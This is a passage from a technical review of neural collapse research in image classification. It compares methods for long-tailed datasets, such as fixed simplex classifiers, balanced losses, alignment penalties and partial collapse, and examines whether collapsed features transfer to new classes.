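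Copying an image $R$ times has the same effect on the total loss as multiplying that image's loss by $R$. The second method, inverse-frequency weighting, can greatly reduce accuracy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR100-LT with nine weightings. Inverse-frequency weighting scored 47.7% against 45.5% for plain cross-entropy at $R=50$, but 38.2% against 41.6% at $R=100$ and 25.3% against 36.8% at $R=200$. The smallest classes at $R=200$ have two or three images, each with about 200 times the weight of an image from the largest class. A network can make this loss small by memorising those few images. So a loss whose theoretical optimum is a perfect simplex can still produce a worse classifier than one whose optimum is lopsided.

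### Freezing the final layer

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, applied Zhu and colleagues' idea of freezing the classifier as a simplex ETF to imbalanced data. They proved that in the layer-peeled model every optimal feature then points along its own class's vector, whatever the class sizes. With the classifier fixed, each feature has its own separate term in the loss, so class sizes do not affect its optimum, and the symmetry of the simplex makes its own class's vector the best direction. Fixing the classifier also prevents minority collapse, in which the classifier vectors of rare classes merge.

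They also replaced the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy pulls a feature towards its own class's vector and pushes it away from the others, and when the feature starts near a wrong vector, the push can send it in a poor direction. With the classifier vectors already spread out, they argue, the push is unnecessary. Their dot-regression loss keeps only the pull. For a feature $h$ of length 1, a class vector $w_y$ of length $\ell_y$ and an angle $\theta$ between the two, it is

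$$\mathcal{L}_{DR}=\frac{1}{2\ell_y}\bigl(\langle w_y,h\rangle-\ell_y\bigr)^2=\frac{\ell_y}{2}\,(1-\cos\theta)^2 .$$

In the second form, the length of the class vector acts as a weight on the loss. All the lengths are equal in a true simplex ETF, but Yang and colleagues set $\ell_k = N/(Kn_k)$ for a class of $n_k$ examples, so each class's total weight is $n_k\ell_k/N = 1/K$. The method therefore combines fixed simplex directions with inverse-frequency weighting, and a comparison with unweighted cross-entropy tests the two together.

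Accuracy with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR10-LT rose from 67.3% to 71.9% at $R=200$ and from 78.6% to 81.0% at $R=50$. On CIFAR100-LT at $R=200$, it rose from 38.7% to 40.9%. The average gain over four small datasets was 2.0 points for ResNet and 1.1 for DenseNet, but DenseNet lost accuracy on some of them (0.7 points on CIFAR10-LT at $R=50$). On ImageNet-LT, a ResNet-50 gained 7.2 points after 90 epochs (34.6% to 41.8%) but only 0.4 after 180 (44.3% to 44.7%), so most of the benefit there was faster training. Yang and colleagues did not report tail accuracy.

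Their ablation on CIFAR10-LT separates the effect of the frozen classifier from that of the new loss. Freezing alone, with cross-entropy, helped at $R=100$ and $R=50$, made little difference at $R=10$ or on balanced data, and failed at $R=200$. It also failed when combined with Mixup, an augmentation that trains on blends of two images. Adding the dot-regression loss gave gains at $R=50$, $100$ and $200$, with and without Mixup. A learnable classifier with class-weighted cross-entropy generally did worse than the full method, so weighting does not account for the whole gain on CIFAR10-LT. The comparisons on the other datasets use plain cross-entropy. None of the experiments isolates the effect of the simplex by comparing it with a classifier frozen at other angles.

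### Balancing the pull and the push

Instead of freezing the classifier vectors, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, correct the imbalance between the pull and the push on them. Their attraction-repulsion-balanced (ARB) loss inserts ratios of class sizes into the cross-entropy. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $y$ for the correct class, it is

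$$\mathcal{L}_{ARB}=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_y}\,e^{z_k}}=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{z_k}} .$$

Multiplying top and bottom by $n_y$ gives the second form, which is ordinary cross-entropy after adding $\log n_k$ to each score. This loss was already known in long-tailed learning as balanced softmax, which Ren and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule in 2020. It is also a form of logit adjustment. During training, the network fits $n_k e^{z_k}$ to the class probabilities of the imbalanced data. At test time the counts are left out, and $e^{z_k}$ alone gives the probabilities for equally common classes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a "similar formulation" and present their derivation as the new part. On the large datasets, they use class sizes from the whole training set, which makes the two losses algebraically the same. On CIFAR, they instead count the examples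 of each class within each batch.

The loss raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 70.4% with plain cross-entropy to 83.3% on CIFAR10-LT at $R=100$, and from 38.4% to 47.2% on CIFAR100-LT. On ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50, tail accuracy rose from 13.1% to 38.3% and overall accuracy from 45.6% to 52.8%, but accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell from 65.5% to 60.2%. The classifier vectors also ended closer to a simplex. However, the Bayes argument predicts the accuracy gain without reference to angles, so the gain is weak evidence that the geometry helps.

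### Moving the class means as well

A simplex classifier is of little use if the features do not line up with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification*, found that the class means of rare classes squeeze together, as do the classifier vectors. When they trained with the fixed ETF classifier and dot-regression loss on long-tailed CIFAR, the means stayed well away from the fixed vectors. Yang and colleagues' theorem describes the optimum for features that can move freely, and the real networks did not reach it.

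Their method, AllNC, therefore penalises both sets of vectors. For unit-length centred class means $\tilde\mu_k$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_p=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\tilde\mu_i^\top\tilde\mu_j-\rho_{ij}\bigr)^2,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and $-1/(K-1)$ otherwise, and a second copy of the penalty applies to the classifier vectors. A contrastive loss pulls each feature towards its class mean and towards the feature of another augmented view of the same image. A schedule moves gradually from ordinary cross-entropy to a class-reweighted loss as training proceeds. The method also uses RandAugment, a strong form of data augmentation.

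On CIFAR100-LT at $R=100$ with a ResNet-32, AllNC scored 56.6%, against 38.4% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet-LT with a ResNeXt-50, AllNC raised overall accuracy from 41.6% to 56.5% and tail accuracy from 5.8% to 32.6%. On iNaturalist, it raised overall accuracy from 61.7% to 71.5% and tail accuracy from 56.2% to 70.8%. In the CIFAR100-LT ablation, little of the improvement came from the simplex penalty.

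| CIFAR100-LT, $R=100$ | Classes over 100 images | Tail classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AllNC | 77.7 | 33.4 | 56.6 |
| Without the simplex penalty | 79.1 | 30.2 | 55.6 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 77.1 | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| Without the gradual schedule | 63.3 | 40.2 | 53.2 |

The simplex penalty adds 3.2 points on tail classes and 1.1 overall, out of an 18-point gap to plain cross-entropy. Part of the tail gain is a trade-off with the largest classes, which lose 1.5 points. The schedule affects the tail far more. Changing the parameter that sets its speed moved tail accuracy between 25.9% and 33.6%, while overall accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points. AllNC also scored 83.8% on the full, balanced CIFAR-100, where a plain network with simple augmentation scored 75.3%. Preventing minority collapse cannot explain that 8-point gain, because the classes are balanced. The obvious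 candidates are the augmentation and the contrastive loss.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, focus on NC3, the alignment between each class mean and its classifier vector. Their simplest method adds the penalty $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(1-\cos(w_k,\mu_k))$ to the existing loss. One variant rotates the classifier vectors towards the means during training, and another removes the part of the gradient that would turn them away from the means.

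The theoretical argument assumes that the class means and the classifier vectors each form a perfect simplex, with small Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ around the means. The probability of an error then behaves like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. Rotating the classifier's simplex so that every vector is at an angle $\alpha$ to its class mean reduces $\beta$ to at most $\cos^2\alpha$ of its best value. The exponent therefore loses at least a quarter of its size at 30 degrees and at least three quarters at 60 degrees. The argument applies equally to common and rare classes, so it explains why misalignment is bad in general but not why rare classes suffer most.

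Wang, Gao and Xie reversed the sign of the penalty on CIFAR-100, which drove the means and classifier vectors apart, and accuracy fell below the baseline. With the normal sign, accuracy on CIFAR100-LT at $R=100$ rose from 42.1% to 44.3% for cross-entropy, from 45.3% to 46.3% for the fixed ETF classifier with dot-regression, and from 47.2% to 51.1% for the ARB loss. The ARB gain probably overstates the penalty's effect, because the ARB baseline comes from the earlier paper. Wherever they reran the baseline on CIFAR100-LT, the penalty added between 1.1 and 2.2 points. On ImageNet-LT it added 0.4 to 0.6.

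### Against methods that ignore collapse

Some of the strongest methods for long-tailed data were developed without reference to neural collapse. Classifier retraining learns features on the imbalanced data as usual, freezes them, and then trains a new final layer with equal sampling from every class. Weight scaling keeps the directions of the original classifier vectors and adjusts only their lengths. MiSLAS, a two-stage method, adds Mixup and smooths labels more strongly for larger classes. Deferred reweighting trains normally at first and adds class weights late in training. LDAM requires larger margins for rarer classes.

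The table compares these with the collapse-inspired methods on one dataset and one backbone, using figures from Xie and colleagues and from Wang, Gao and Xie. Where the two papers' scores for a method differ, the table shows both.

| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | Overall | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 44.3–45.6 | 13.1 |
| Fixed ETF classifier, dot-regression | 44.7 | – |
| Cross-entropy, deferred reweighting | 47.1–48.5 | – |
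| LDAM, deferred reweighting | 47.7–48.8 | – |
| Classifier retraining, Mixup | 51.7 | 30.2 |
| Weight scaling, Mixup | 52.0 | 31.6 |
| MiSLAS | 52.7 | 35.8 |
| ARB loss | 52.8 | 38.3 |
| ARB loss with alignment | 53.6 | – |

The fixed ETF classifier, which imposes the geometry most directly, performs on par with plain cross-entropy and worse than a simple change to the timing of class weights. The ARB loss performs best, but it is equivalent to logit adjustment. Differences of about a point mean little because the methods were trained with different recipes, though on the same backbones.

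Results on the other large datasets look similar. On Places-LT with a ResNet-152, the ARB loss reached 39.7% overall and 32.1% on tail classes, against 40.4% and 36.1% for MiSLAS. On iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, it reached 71.7% both overall and on tail classes, against 71.6% and 70.4%. Retraining the classifier also improves methods that already encourage collapse. A 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, which regularises features towards the collapsed pattern, scored 53.0% on ImageNet-LT with a ResNeXt-50 and deferred reweighting. Retraining the classifier raised this to 54.5%, which suggests that imposing the geometry had not already produced the best classifier.

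### The case for leaving rare classes spread out

Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026) argue in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* that these methods use the wrong target. They accept the simplex arrangement of the class means but reject shrinking each rare class to a point. They object that this target comes from the unconstrained features model, which includes no test data and in which full collapse is optimal whether a class has five images or five thousand.

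They replace it with a small statistical model of one class. Let $s$ be the within-class spread and $n$ the number of training images. A test image lies at an average distance $\gamma - as$ from the decision boundary, so spread costs some separation. Random variation around that average has variance $\sigma^2 + \phi(s)/n$, where the second part is the error from learning the class from only $n$ images. The image is misclassified when the sum falls below zero, so the error rate depends on

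$$g(s)=\frac{\gamma-as}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\phi(s)/n}},$$

and a larger $g$ is better. The central assumption is that $\phi$ falls as $s$ rises from zero: a network that squeezes a class less hard learns a more reliable map from images to features. If it falls steeply enough, some spread is better than none for every class smaller than

$$n^*=\frac{-\gamma\,\phi'(0)-2a\,\phi(0)}{2a\sigma^2}.$$

If $\phi$ keeps falling, the best spread is also larger for rarer classes. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, and nobody has measured $\phi$, so we cannot use the model to tell whether $n^*$ is 5 or 5,000. Hwang and colleagues support the assumption by citing Hui and colleagues, who found that training collapse and performance on new data can move in opposite directions. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is for rare classes.

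They implement the idea with two controls on a network with a fixed ETF classifier. The first is a gate, a single extra layer that selects which coordinates of a feature vector to keep. In training the gate turns each coordinate on or off, and at test time it multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1. The gate is meant to make different classes use different coordinates, so that rare classes have directions of their own.

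The second control is a margin of $0.71/n_k^{1/4}$, which the loss subtracts from the score of the correct class during training, so the network must score that class further above the others. The margin is 0.15 for a class of 500 images and 0.47 for a class of five. Because the simplex puts every pair of classifier vectors the same distance apart, the margin gives a rare class the same extra separation from every other class. It does not require the class to stay spread out, and Hwang and colleagues say that it guarantees no particular spread. They also apply logit adjustment after training.

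Each cell below gives overall accuracy, then tail accuracy. The most informative comparison is with weight balancing, which tunes weight decay and limits the lengths of the classifier vectors.

| Dataset and backbone | Plain cross-entropy | Weight balancing | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-LT ($R=100$), ResNet-34 | 38.5 / 11.9 (other backbone) | 53.4 / 32.6 | 54.7 / 31.7 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | 44.4 / 7.7 | 53.9 / 41.5 | 56.9 / 38.9 |
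| Places-LT, ResNet-152 | 30.2 / 8.2 | – | 41.2 / 35.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018, ResNet-50 | 65.8 / 61.7 | 70.0 / 69.4 | 73.5 / 73.3 |

The method beat a fixed ETF classifier designed for full collapse, both overall and on tail classes, by 1.7 and 1.8 points respectively on CIFAR100-LT and by 4.3 and 2.9 points on ImageNet-LT. On iNaturalist, the method uses an ordinary learned final layer instead of an ETF, because a simplex of 8,142 vectors needs at least 8,141 dimensions and the features have only 2,048.

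Hwang and colleagues report the best overall accuracy among the methods they compare, but they omit several strong ones. AllNC, which aims for full collapse, reached 56.6% on CIFAR100-LT with a ResNet-32. A version of AllNC that also evens out the lengths of the classifier vectors reached 56.9% on ImageNet-LT with the same ResNeXt-50, matching partial collapse, although its tail accuracy was only 33.7%. On Places-LT, MiSLAS has slightly higher tail accuracy (36.1%). These scores therefore do not show whether full or partial collapse is the better aim.

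In the ablations, removing the margin loss cut tail accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 31.7% to 26.7%, and removing the gate cut it to 30.6%. On ImageNet-LT, the same changes cut it from 38.9% to 27.5% and 30.7%, respectively. Giving every class the same margin of 0.71 lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR100-LT to 52.8%, so the benefit comes from the extra margin for rare classes. But LDAM already used margins that grow with rarity, with the same fourth root, and did not use partial collapse to justify them.

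Rare classes did stay more spread out with the margin loss. On test images from CIFAR100-LT, the spread of tail classes was 1.76 times that of the largest classes, compared with 1.33 times without the margin loss. This fits the theory, but test features scatter more for any class that a network has learned poorly, so a wide spread is not necessarily a benefit. Measured over all classes together, the full model was the most collapsed. Its ratio of between-class to within-class scatter on training images was about 99,000, compared with about 34,000 without the margin loss. Hwang and colleagues answer that tail classes contain too few images to affect the total, which is fair, but their model would still rank as closest to the state they argue against on a standard collapse measure.

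For their most direct evidence, they added a penalty that pulls the features of tail classes towards their class means, and trained three networks at each penalty strength.

| Penalty strength | Tail spread, training images | Tail spread, test images | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.333 | 33.3 ± 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.293 | 32.2 ± 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.275 | 30.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.267 | 29.7 ± 1.7 |

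Squeezing the tail classes lowered their accuracy at each step in all three sets of runs. This is the best evidence so far that pushing rare classes towards full collapse can reduce their accuracy, though it comes from one dataset and one network. Most of the shrinkage in training spread happens at the first step, but most of the loss of accuracy comes later, when the spread is no longer falling steadily. The penalty may therefore be lowering accuracy in some other way, for instance by competing with the classification loss over what the shared layers learn. Hwang and colleagues say that the experiment does not show that spread alone causes the change.

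The main results in the benchmark tables come from a single random seed, but the standard deviations show that tail accuracy on CIFAR100-LT varies by more than a point between seeds. Weight balancing's one-point lead on tail classes there could easily be chance.

Another way to relax the target is to let each class collapse to several prototypes instead of one point. *Neural Collapse to Multiple Centers for Imbalanced Data* (Yan and colleagues, 2024) does this, and tail classes benefit most, according to Wang, Gao and Xie's description of the method. Like partial collapse, it is based on the idea that a single point is too narrow a summary of a rare class, but it keeps the clusters tight.

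### Weights derived from the collapsed target

Five months before the paper by Hwang and colleagues, Wang, Tong and colleagues had taken the opposite view and used full collapse to decide how much weight each class should get. Under exact collapse all classes occupy equivalent positions, so they all have the same average loss. Conversely, if the average losses stay unequal, the network cannot be approaching a simplex ETF. They therefore choose the weight $v_k$ of each class to bring its weighted loss $v_kL_k$ close to the mean loss $\bar L$, while keeping $v_k$ near 1. The solution is

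$$v_k=\frac{\bar L\,L_k+\alpha}{L_k^2+\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights stay near 1. The method recomputes them for every batch. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches.

The formula gives a weight above 1 to classes with below-average loss and a weight below 1 to classes with above-average loss. Rare classes usually have higher loss, so the batch weights alone would tend to give them less weight. The formula also aims to equalize the weighted losses, whereas collapse makes the unweighted losses equal. The method still works in practice. On CIFAR100-LT at $R=100$, the batch weights raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7%, the batch-frequency factor alone raised it to 45.4%, and the two together raised it to 47.9%. The losses of the different classes also ended closer together than under any of the other weightings. The derivation from collapse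 does not explain well why the batch weights help.

On ImageNet-LT, the weights raised plain cross-entropy from 44.1% to 46.4% overall, but tail accuracy was still only 8.3%. Added to GLMC, a method built on heavy data augmentation, they raised overall accuracy from 56.3% to 57.6% and tail accuracy from 30.4% to 38.8%. On iNaturalist, they raised GLMC's accuracy from 72.2% to 74.9%. Both combinations score higher overall than partial collapse does, though GLMC supplies most of that accuracy. The weights therefore do not replace a strong base method, and the two papers test their opposing ideas on different base methods.

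Wang, Tong and colleagues also tracked the collapse measures under each weighting on CIFAR100-LT. Most of the methods reached low NC1 values, although their accuracies ranged from 38% to 48%. Tight training clusters are therefore a weak indicator of accuracy on long-tailed data. NC2 and NC3 were more informative, and the most accurate method had the lowest values of both. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that in the two cases where the fixed ETF classifier failed to improve alignment, it also failed to improve accuracy.

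These are correlations with overall accuracy, and rebalancing the loss can produce them because it both moves the vectors towards a simplex and stops the classifier from favouring common classes. The two interventions that act on the geometry more directly, the alignment penalty and AllNC's simplex penalty, suggest that NC2 and NC3 have a real effect of about one to three points. For NC1, the only intervention on rare classes suggests an effect in the opposite direction.

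### What equal spacing assumes about the test data

A simplex places the boundary between any two classes halfway between their means. This is right when the two classes are equally common at test time and equally spread out, and when misclassifying either is equally serious. Classes are equally common in the benchmarks' test sets by design, but not in many applications.

Suppose that the means of a common and a rare class are a distance $d$ apart, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around each. If the common class is $R$ times as frequent at test time, the boundary with the fewest errors lies $\sigma^2\ln R/d$ from the midpoint, towards the rare class. For $d=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $R=100$, the shift is 0.18. The midpoint boundary misclassifies 0.6% of each class. The shifted boundary misclassifies 5.7% of the rare class and 0.03% of the common one, so it makes about a seventh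 as many errors in total on data with this imbalance. A bias towards common classes is a fault only if the test data are more balanced than the training data or if errors on rare classes matter more. A frozen simplex builds this choice into the classifier, whereas logit adjustment makes it explicit and lets a user change it after training.

Equal spacing also treats every pair of classes as equally easy to confuse. The simplex places "whale" as far from "dolphin" as from "bus". In CIFAR100-LT, "whale" has 6 training images and "dolphin" 119, while "streetcar" has 11 and "bus" 262. Hwang and colleagues found that their network still mistook whales for dolphins and streetcars for buses, and they attribute these errors to visual similarity rather than to the long tail.

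The more basic limit is that every method here arranges the features of training images. A large network can map 50 images to a single point whatever they show, as Zhu and colleagues showed by training on random labels. How it maps an unseen image depends on whether it has learned features that the whole class shares, and 50 examples may not reveal them.

In the contraction experiment, the spread of tail classes was about 80 times larger on test images than on training images, even without the penalty. The weakest penalty cut the training spread by three quarters but the test spread by only 12%. The classes were already almost perfectly collapsed on the training images, with balanced accuracy of at least 99.6%, yet the network recognised only a third of the test images.

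## Do features that collapse in pretraining transfer to new classes?

The methods for rare classes had at least a few training images of each class, but in transfer learning, the pretraining data includes no examples of the new classes. The usual procedure is to train a large network on the source classes, freeze it up to the last-layer features, and fit a small classifier to the few labeled examples of the new classes. Some researchers credit collapse on the source classes with making this work, while others have found that collapse hinders transfer.

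### From source classes to new ones

Galanti and colleagues argue that features that collapse in pretraining do transfer to new classes. They first bound the CDNV of unseen examples, then extend the bound to unseen classes, and finally show that a low CDNV implies a low error rate.

The extension treats whole classes as data points. Suppose that the source and target classes are independent draws from one population of classes. The $l$ source classes are then a random sample from that population, and the average CDNV in the sample should be close to the average in the population, much as in an opinion poll. With probability at least $1-\delta$, two new classes $c$ and $c'$ satisfy

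$$\mathbb{E}\,V_{cc'} \;\le\; \operatorname{Avg}_{i\neq j} V_{ij} \;+\; \Bigl(8+\frac{16S}{\Delta}\Bigr)\frac{\sqrt{2\pi\log l}\;\mathcal{R}}{(l-1)\,\Delta^2} \;+\; \Bigl(1+\frac{4B}{\Delta}\Bigr)\frac{2S\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{l}\,\Delta^2}.$$

The average on the right is over pairs of source classes. $S$ is the largest variance of any class, $B$ the largest length of any feature vector, and $\mathcal{R}$ the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate feature maps is. $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two class means under any candidate map, which must be above zero for the theorem to hold. For ReLU networks with bounded weights, $\mathcal{R}$ grows like $p\sqrt{l}$, so both error terms shrink at roughly $1/\sqrt{l}$. Adding more images of the same classes does not reduce either term, but going from 5 source classes to 60 cuts both by a factor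 of about 3.5.

The step from CDNV to error is more elementary. Take two classes whose means are a distance $d$ apart. A feature of one class can be nearer to the other mean only if it lies at least $d/2$ from its own, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of this is at most $\operatorname{Var}/(d/2)^2$. If the classes have equal variance, this is $4V$. With $k-1$ wrong classes to choose from, a nearest-mean rule that knew the means exactly would err at most $4(k-1)V$ of the time. Galanti and colleagues prove a version for means estimated from $n$ labeled examples per class:

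$$\text{error} \;\le\; 16\,(k-1)\,V\,\bigl(1+\tfrac1n\bigr).$$

If each class is spherically symmetric in feature space, the last factor improves to $1/p+1/n$, because only a fraction $1/p$ of the spread lies along the line between the two means. For Gaussian classes, the error falls exponentially in $p/V$.

### The few-shot experiments

Galanti and colleagues pretrained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks, then drew random five-class tasks from the target classes, with one or five labeled images per class. For each task they trained a new classifier by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights), so the experiments do not test the theorem's nearest-mean rule. The table compares their accuracies with results they quote for two earlier methods. Prototypical networks are trained specifically for few-shot tasks and use a smaller backbone. The distillation method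 trains an ordinary classifier, then retrains it on its own outputs. Each cell gives one-shot, then five-shot accuracy.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | FC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 49.4 / 68.2 | 55.5 / 72.0 | 35.3 / 48.6 |
| Distillation | 64.8 / 82.1 | 73.9 / 86.9 | 44.6 / 60.9 |
| Galanti and colleagues, basic training | 58.1 / 72.0 | 68.8 / 81.5 | 45.0 / 57.2 |
| The same, learning rate lowered in steps | 60.4 / 72.4 | 70.0 / 81.4 | 43.4 / 54.1 |
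| The same, best network of the first 60 epochs | 61.3 / 74.7 | 72.4 / 82.9 | 45.8 / 56.9 |

The method performs respectably, which is what the comparison was meant to show. Galanti and colleagues noticed that the final phase of training, at the smallest learning rate, overfitted the source classes. As the last two rows show, using a network from before that phase raised accuracy in all six columns, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The source CDNV fell steadily during training in their main runs, so the networks that transferred better were probably also less collapsed.

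CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both use images from CIFAR-100, but FC-100 keeps related classes on the same side of the split between source and target. Its target classes therefore resemble its source classes less, as happens when the two sets don't come from a single population, and five-shot accuracy is about 25 points lower than on CIFAR-FS. Part of the gap arises because FC-100's target classes come from only a few families, which also makes them harder to tell apart.

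The main experiment varied the number of source classes from 5 to 60. With more source classes, the CDNV on the target classes fell and few-shot accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. The CDNV on the source classes tended to rise, however, because the pretraining task was harder. Across these networks, weaker source collapse accompanied stronger target collapse and better transfer. The improvement came from having more source classes, or perhaps from having more images, since the two normally increase together. The target CDNV stayed well above the source CDNV on every dataset except EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

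### How much the bound can explain

Kothapalli points out that the bound can become vacuous when $\Delta$, the smallest distance between any two class means in the whole population, is very small. A single pair of near-identical species could make $\Delta$ tiny while hardly affecting the typical transfer error. A tenfold drop in $\Delta$ multiplies the error terms by 100 to 1,000, and offsetting it would take ten thousand to a million times as many source classes. According to Kothapalli, a 2022 follow-up avoids this problem by bounding the transfer error of ReLU networks in terms of the average source CDNV, with extra terms for depth and weight size.

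The bound on error in terms of CDNV is also loose. Kothapalli reports a network on CIFAR-10 with a test CDNV of about 0.5 whose nearest-mean rule was about 60% accurate. For ten classes, the general bound on the error rate is $16 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 72$, while the actual error rate was about 0.4. For a five-way task with five examples per class, the bound guarantees better results than random guessing only when $V$ is below about 0.01. The theorems explain why source collapse could accompany good transfer, but they do not predict how good the transfer will be.

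Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, offer a possible common cause in the smoothness of the feature map. Their geometric complexity is $GC = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_F^2$, the average squared gradient of the features with respect to the input. They assume a Poincaré inequality, under which the variance of any smooth function is at most $c$ times its average squared gradient, and derive

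$$\operatorname{Avg}_{i\neq j} V_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{c\cdot GC}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

This is useful only if the inequality holds within each class. Applied to the whole dataset, it makes $c\cdot GC$ at least as large as the total variance of the features, which includes the distances between class means. The right-hand side then cannot fall below $(K-1)/2$, or 4.5 for ten classes, however collapsed the network is.

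In experiments by Munn and colleagues on a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches, a stronger weight penalty and a direct penalty on geometric complexity each lowered both the geometric complexity and the average CDNV. They also report that pretrained networks with lower complexity had a lower CDNV on new classes and transferred better. If this holds, low complexity could be causing both the source collapse and the good transfer, and the correlation between them would not mean that collapse helps transfer.

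### Coarse labels

Hui and colleagues argue that full collapse hurts transfer. In their example, a network is pretrained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. Full collapse would map each group to a single point, and a classifier can give only one answer at each point, so accuracy on the ten kinds would be at most 20%. In general, features collapsed to $K$ points allow an accuracy of at most $K/m$ on $m$ equally common classes.

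The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when the features of unseen images collapse completely. Hui and colleagues did not find this in any network they trained, so they tested the idea on networks that had collapsed only partly.

In two experiments, pretraining checkpoints with lower within-class variance on the pretraining images had lower accuracy after fine-tuning on finer classes. The first experiment pretrained a fully connected network with three hidden layers to classify 1,000 MNIST digits as odd or even. The second pretrained a ResNet-18 to separate objects (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) from animals (bird, cat, frog, horse) on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each checkpoint was then given a new final layer, and the whole network was fine-tuned on the original labels, with 500 new images for the ten digits and 10,000 for the eight CIFAR classes.

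This result calls for caution for several reasons. Two source classes are an extreme case, far fewer than the 60 used by Galanti and colleagues or the 1,000 in ImageNet. The checkpoints also differ in training time, and a network trained for longer on one task may be harder to retrain regardless of its features. The MNIST test used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points at 90% accuracy, and Hui and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so the 20% ceiling does not apply to these runs. Hui and colleagues left out linear probes because they did much worse, as one would expect if the frozen features had lost the finer distinctions.

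### Losses that separate the classes more

The problem seen in the two-class experiments persists with a realistic number of classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with nine loss functions, eight networks for each, then fitted linear probes to the frozen features on eight other datasets. The table shows five of the losses and four of the datasets. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, logit normalisation fixes the length of the score vector, and cosine softmax scores each class by angle alone.

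| Pretraining loss | ImageNet | Pets | CIFAR-10 | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 66.3 | 45.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Plain cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, but its features transferred best to most of the datasets. Every loss that beat it on ImageNet also separated the classes more. Kornblith and colleagues measure class separation as $1-\bar d_{\text{within}}/\bar d_{\text{total}}$, where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between two features of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average between any two features. It equals 1 when all the features within each class point in the same direction.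 They conclude that these losses collapse the variation within classes, which raises accuracy on the original task but discards detail that other tasks need.

Cosine softmax lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on Pets and 23.6 on Cars, which fits the coarse-label argument. ImageNet includes about 120 breeds of dog but only about ten kinds of car. The classes in Pets are cat and dog breeds, many of which ImageNet's labels already distinguish. Cars has 196 combinations of make, model and year, which fall inside a few ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this, and the datasets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that 1,000 source classes can still be too coarse for a particular task.

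Loss functions can differ in much besides class separation, so a cleaner comparison varies only the softmax temperature $\tau$, which divides the network's scores before they are turned into probabilities. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in $\tau$ and tested linear probes on ten datasets. On all four collapse measures they tried, networks with stronger collapse transferred worse relative to their ImageNet accuracy.

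### The layer that supplies the features

The harm is mostly near the output. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of differently trained networks using centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The choice of loss made a consistent difference only in the last third of the network. When they fine-tuned all the layers on each new task, the differences in accuracy almost disappeared. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 86.2% for cross-entropy, 86.4% for the best alternatives and 85.1% for cosine softmax. Fine-tuning apparently restores most of the information the last layers had discarded.

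Hui and colleagues saw the same pattern across layers in a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, the layer before it collapsed later and less, and the first layer collapsed least. They call this cascading collapse and describe the result as preliminary.

In deeper networks the compressed part can span many layers. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides a trained network into an extractor that builds the features and a "tunnel" that compresses them on the way to the output and adds little to accuracy on the source classes. The paper places the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe on the source classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. According to later work summarising the paper, the accuracy of probes for new classes falls inside the tunnel along with the numerical rank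 of the features, the number of directions with non-negligible variation.

The means of $K$ fully collapsed classes span at most $K-1$ directions, which is one for a two-class task, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. A network trained on few source classes should therefore discard much more information about its input by its output layer than one trained on many.

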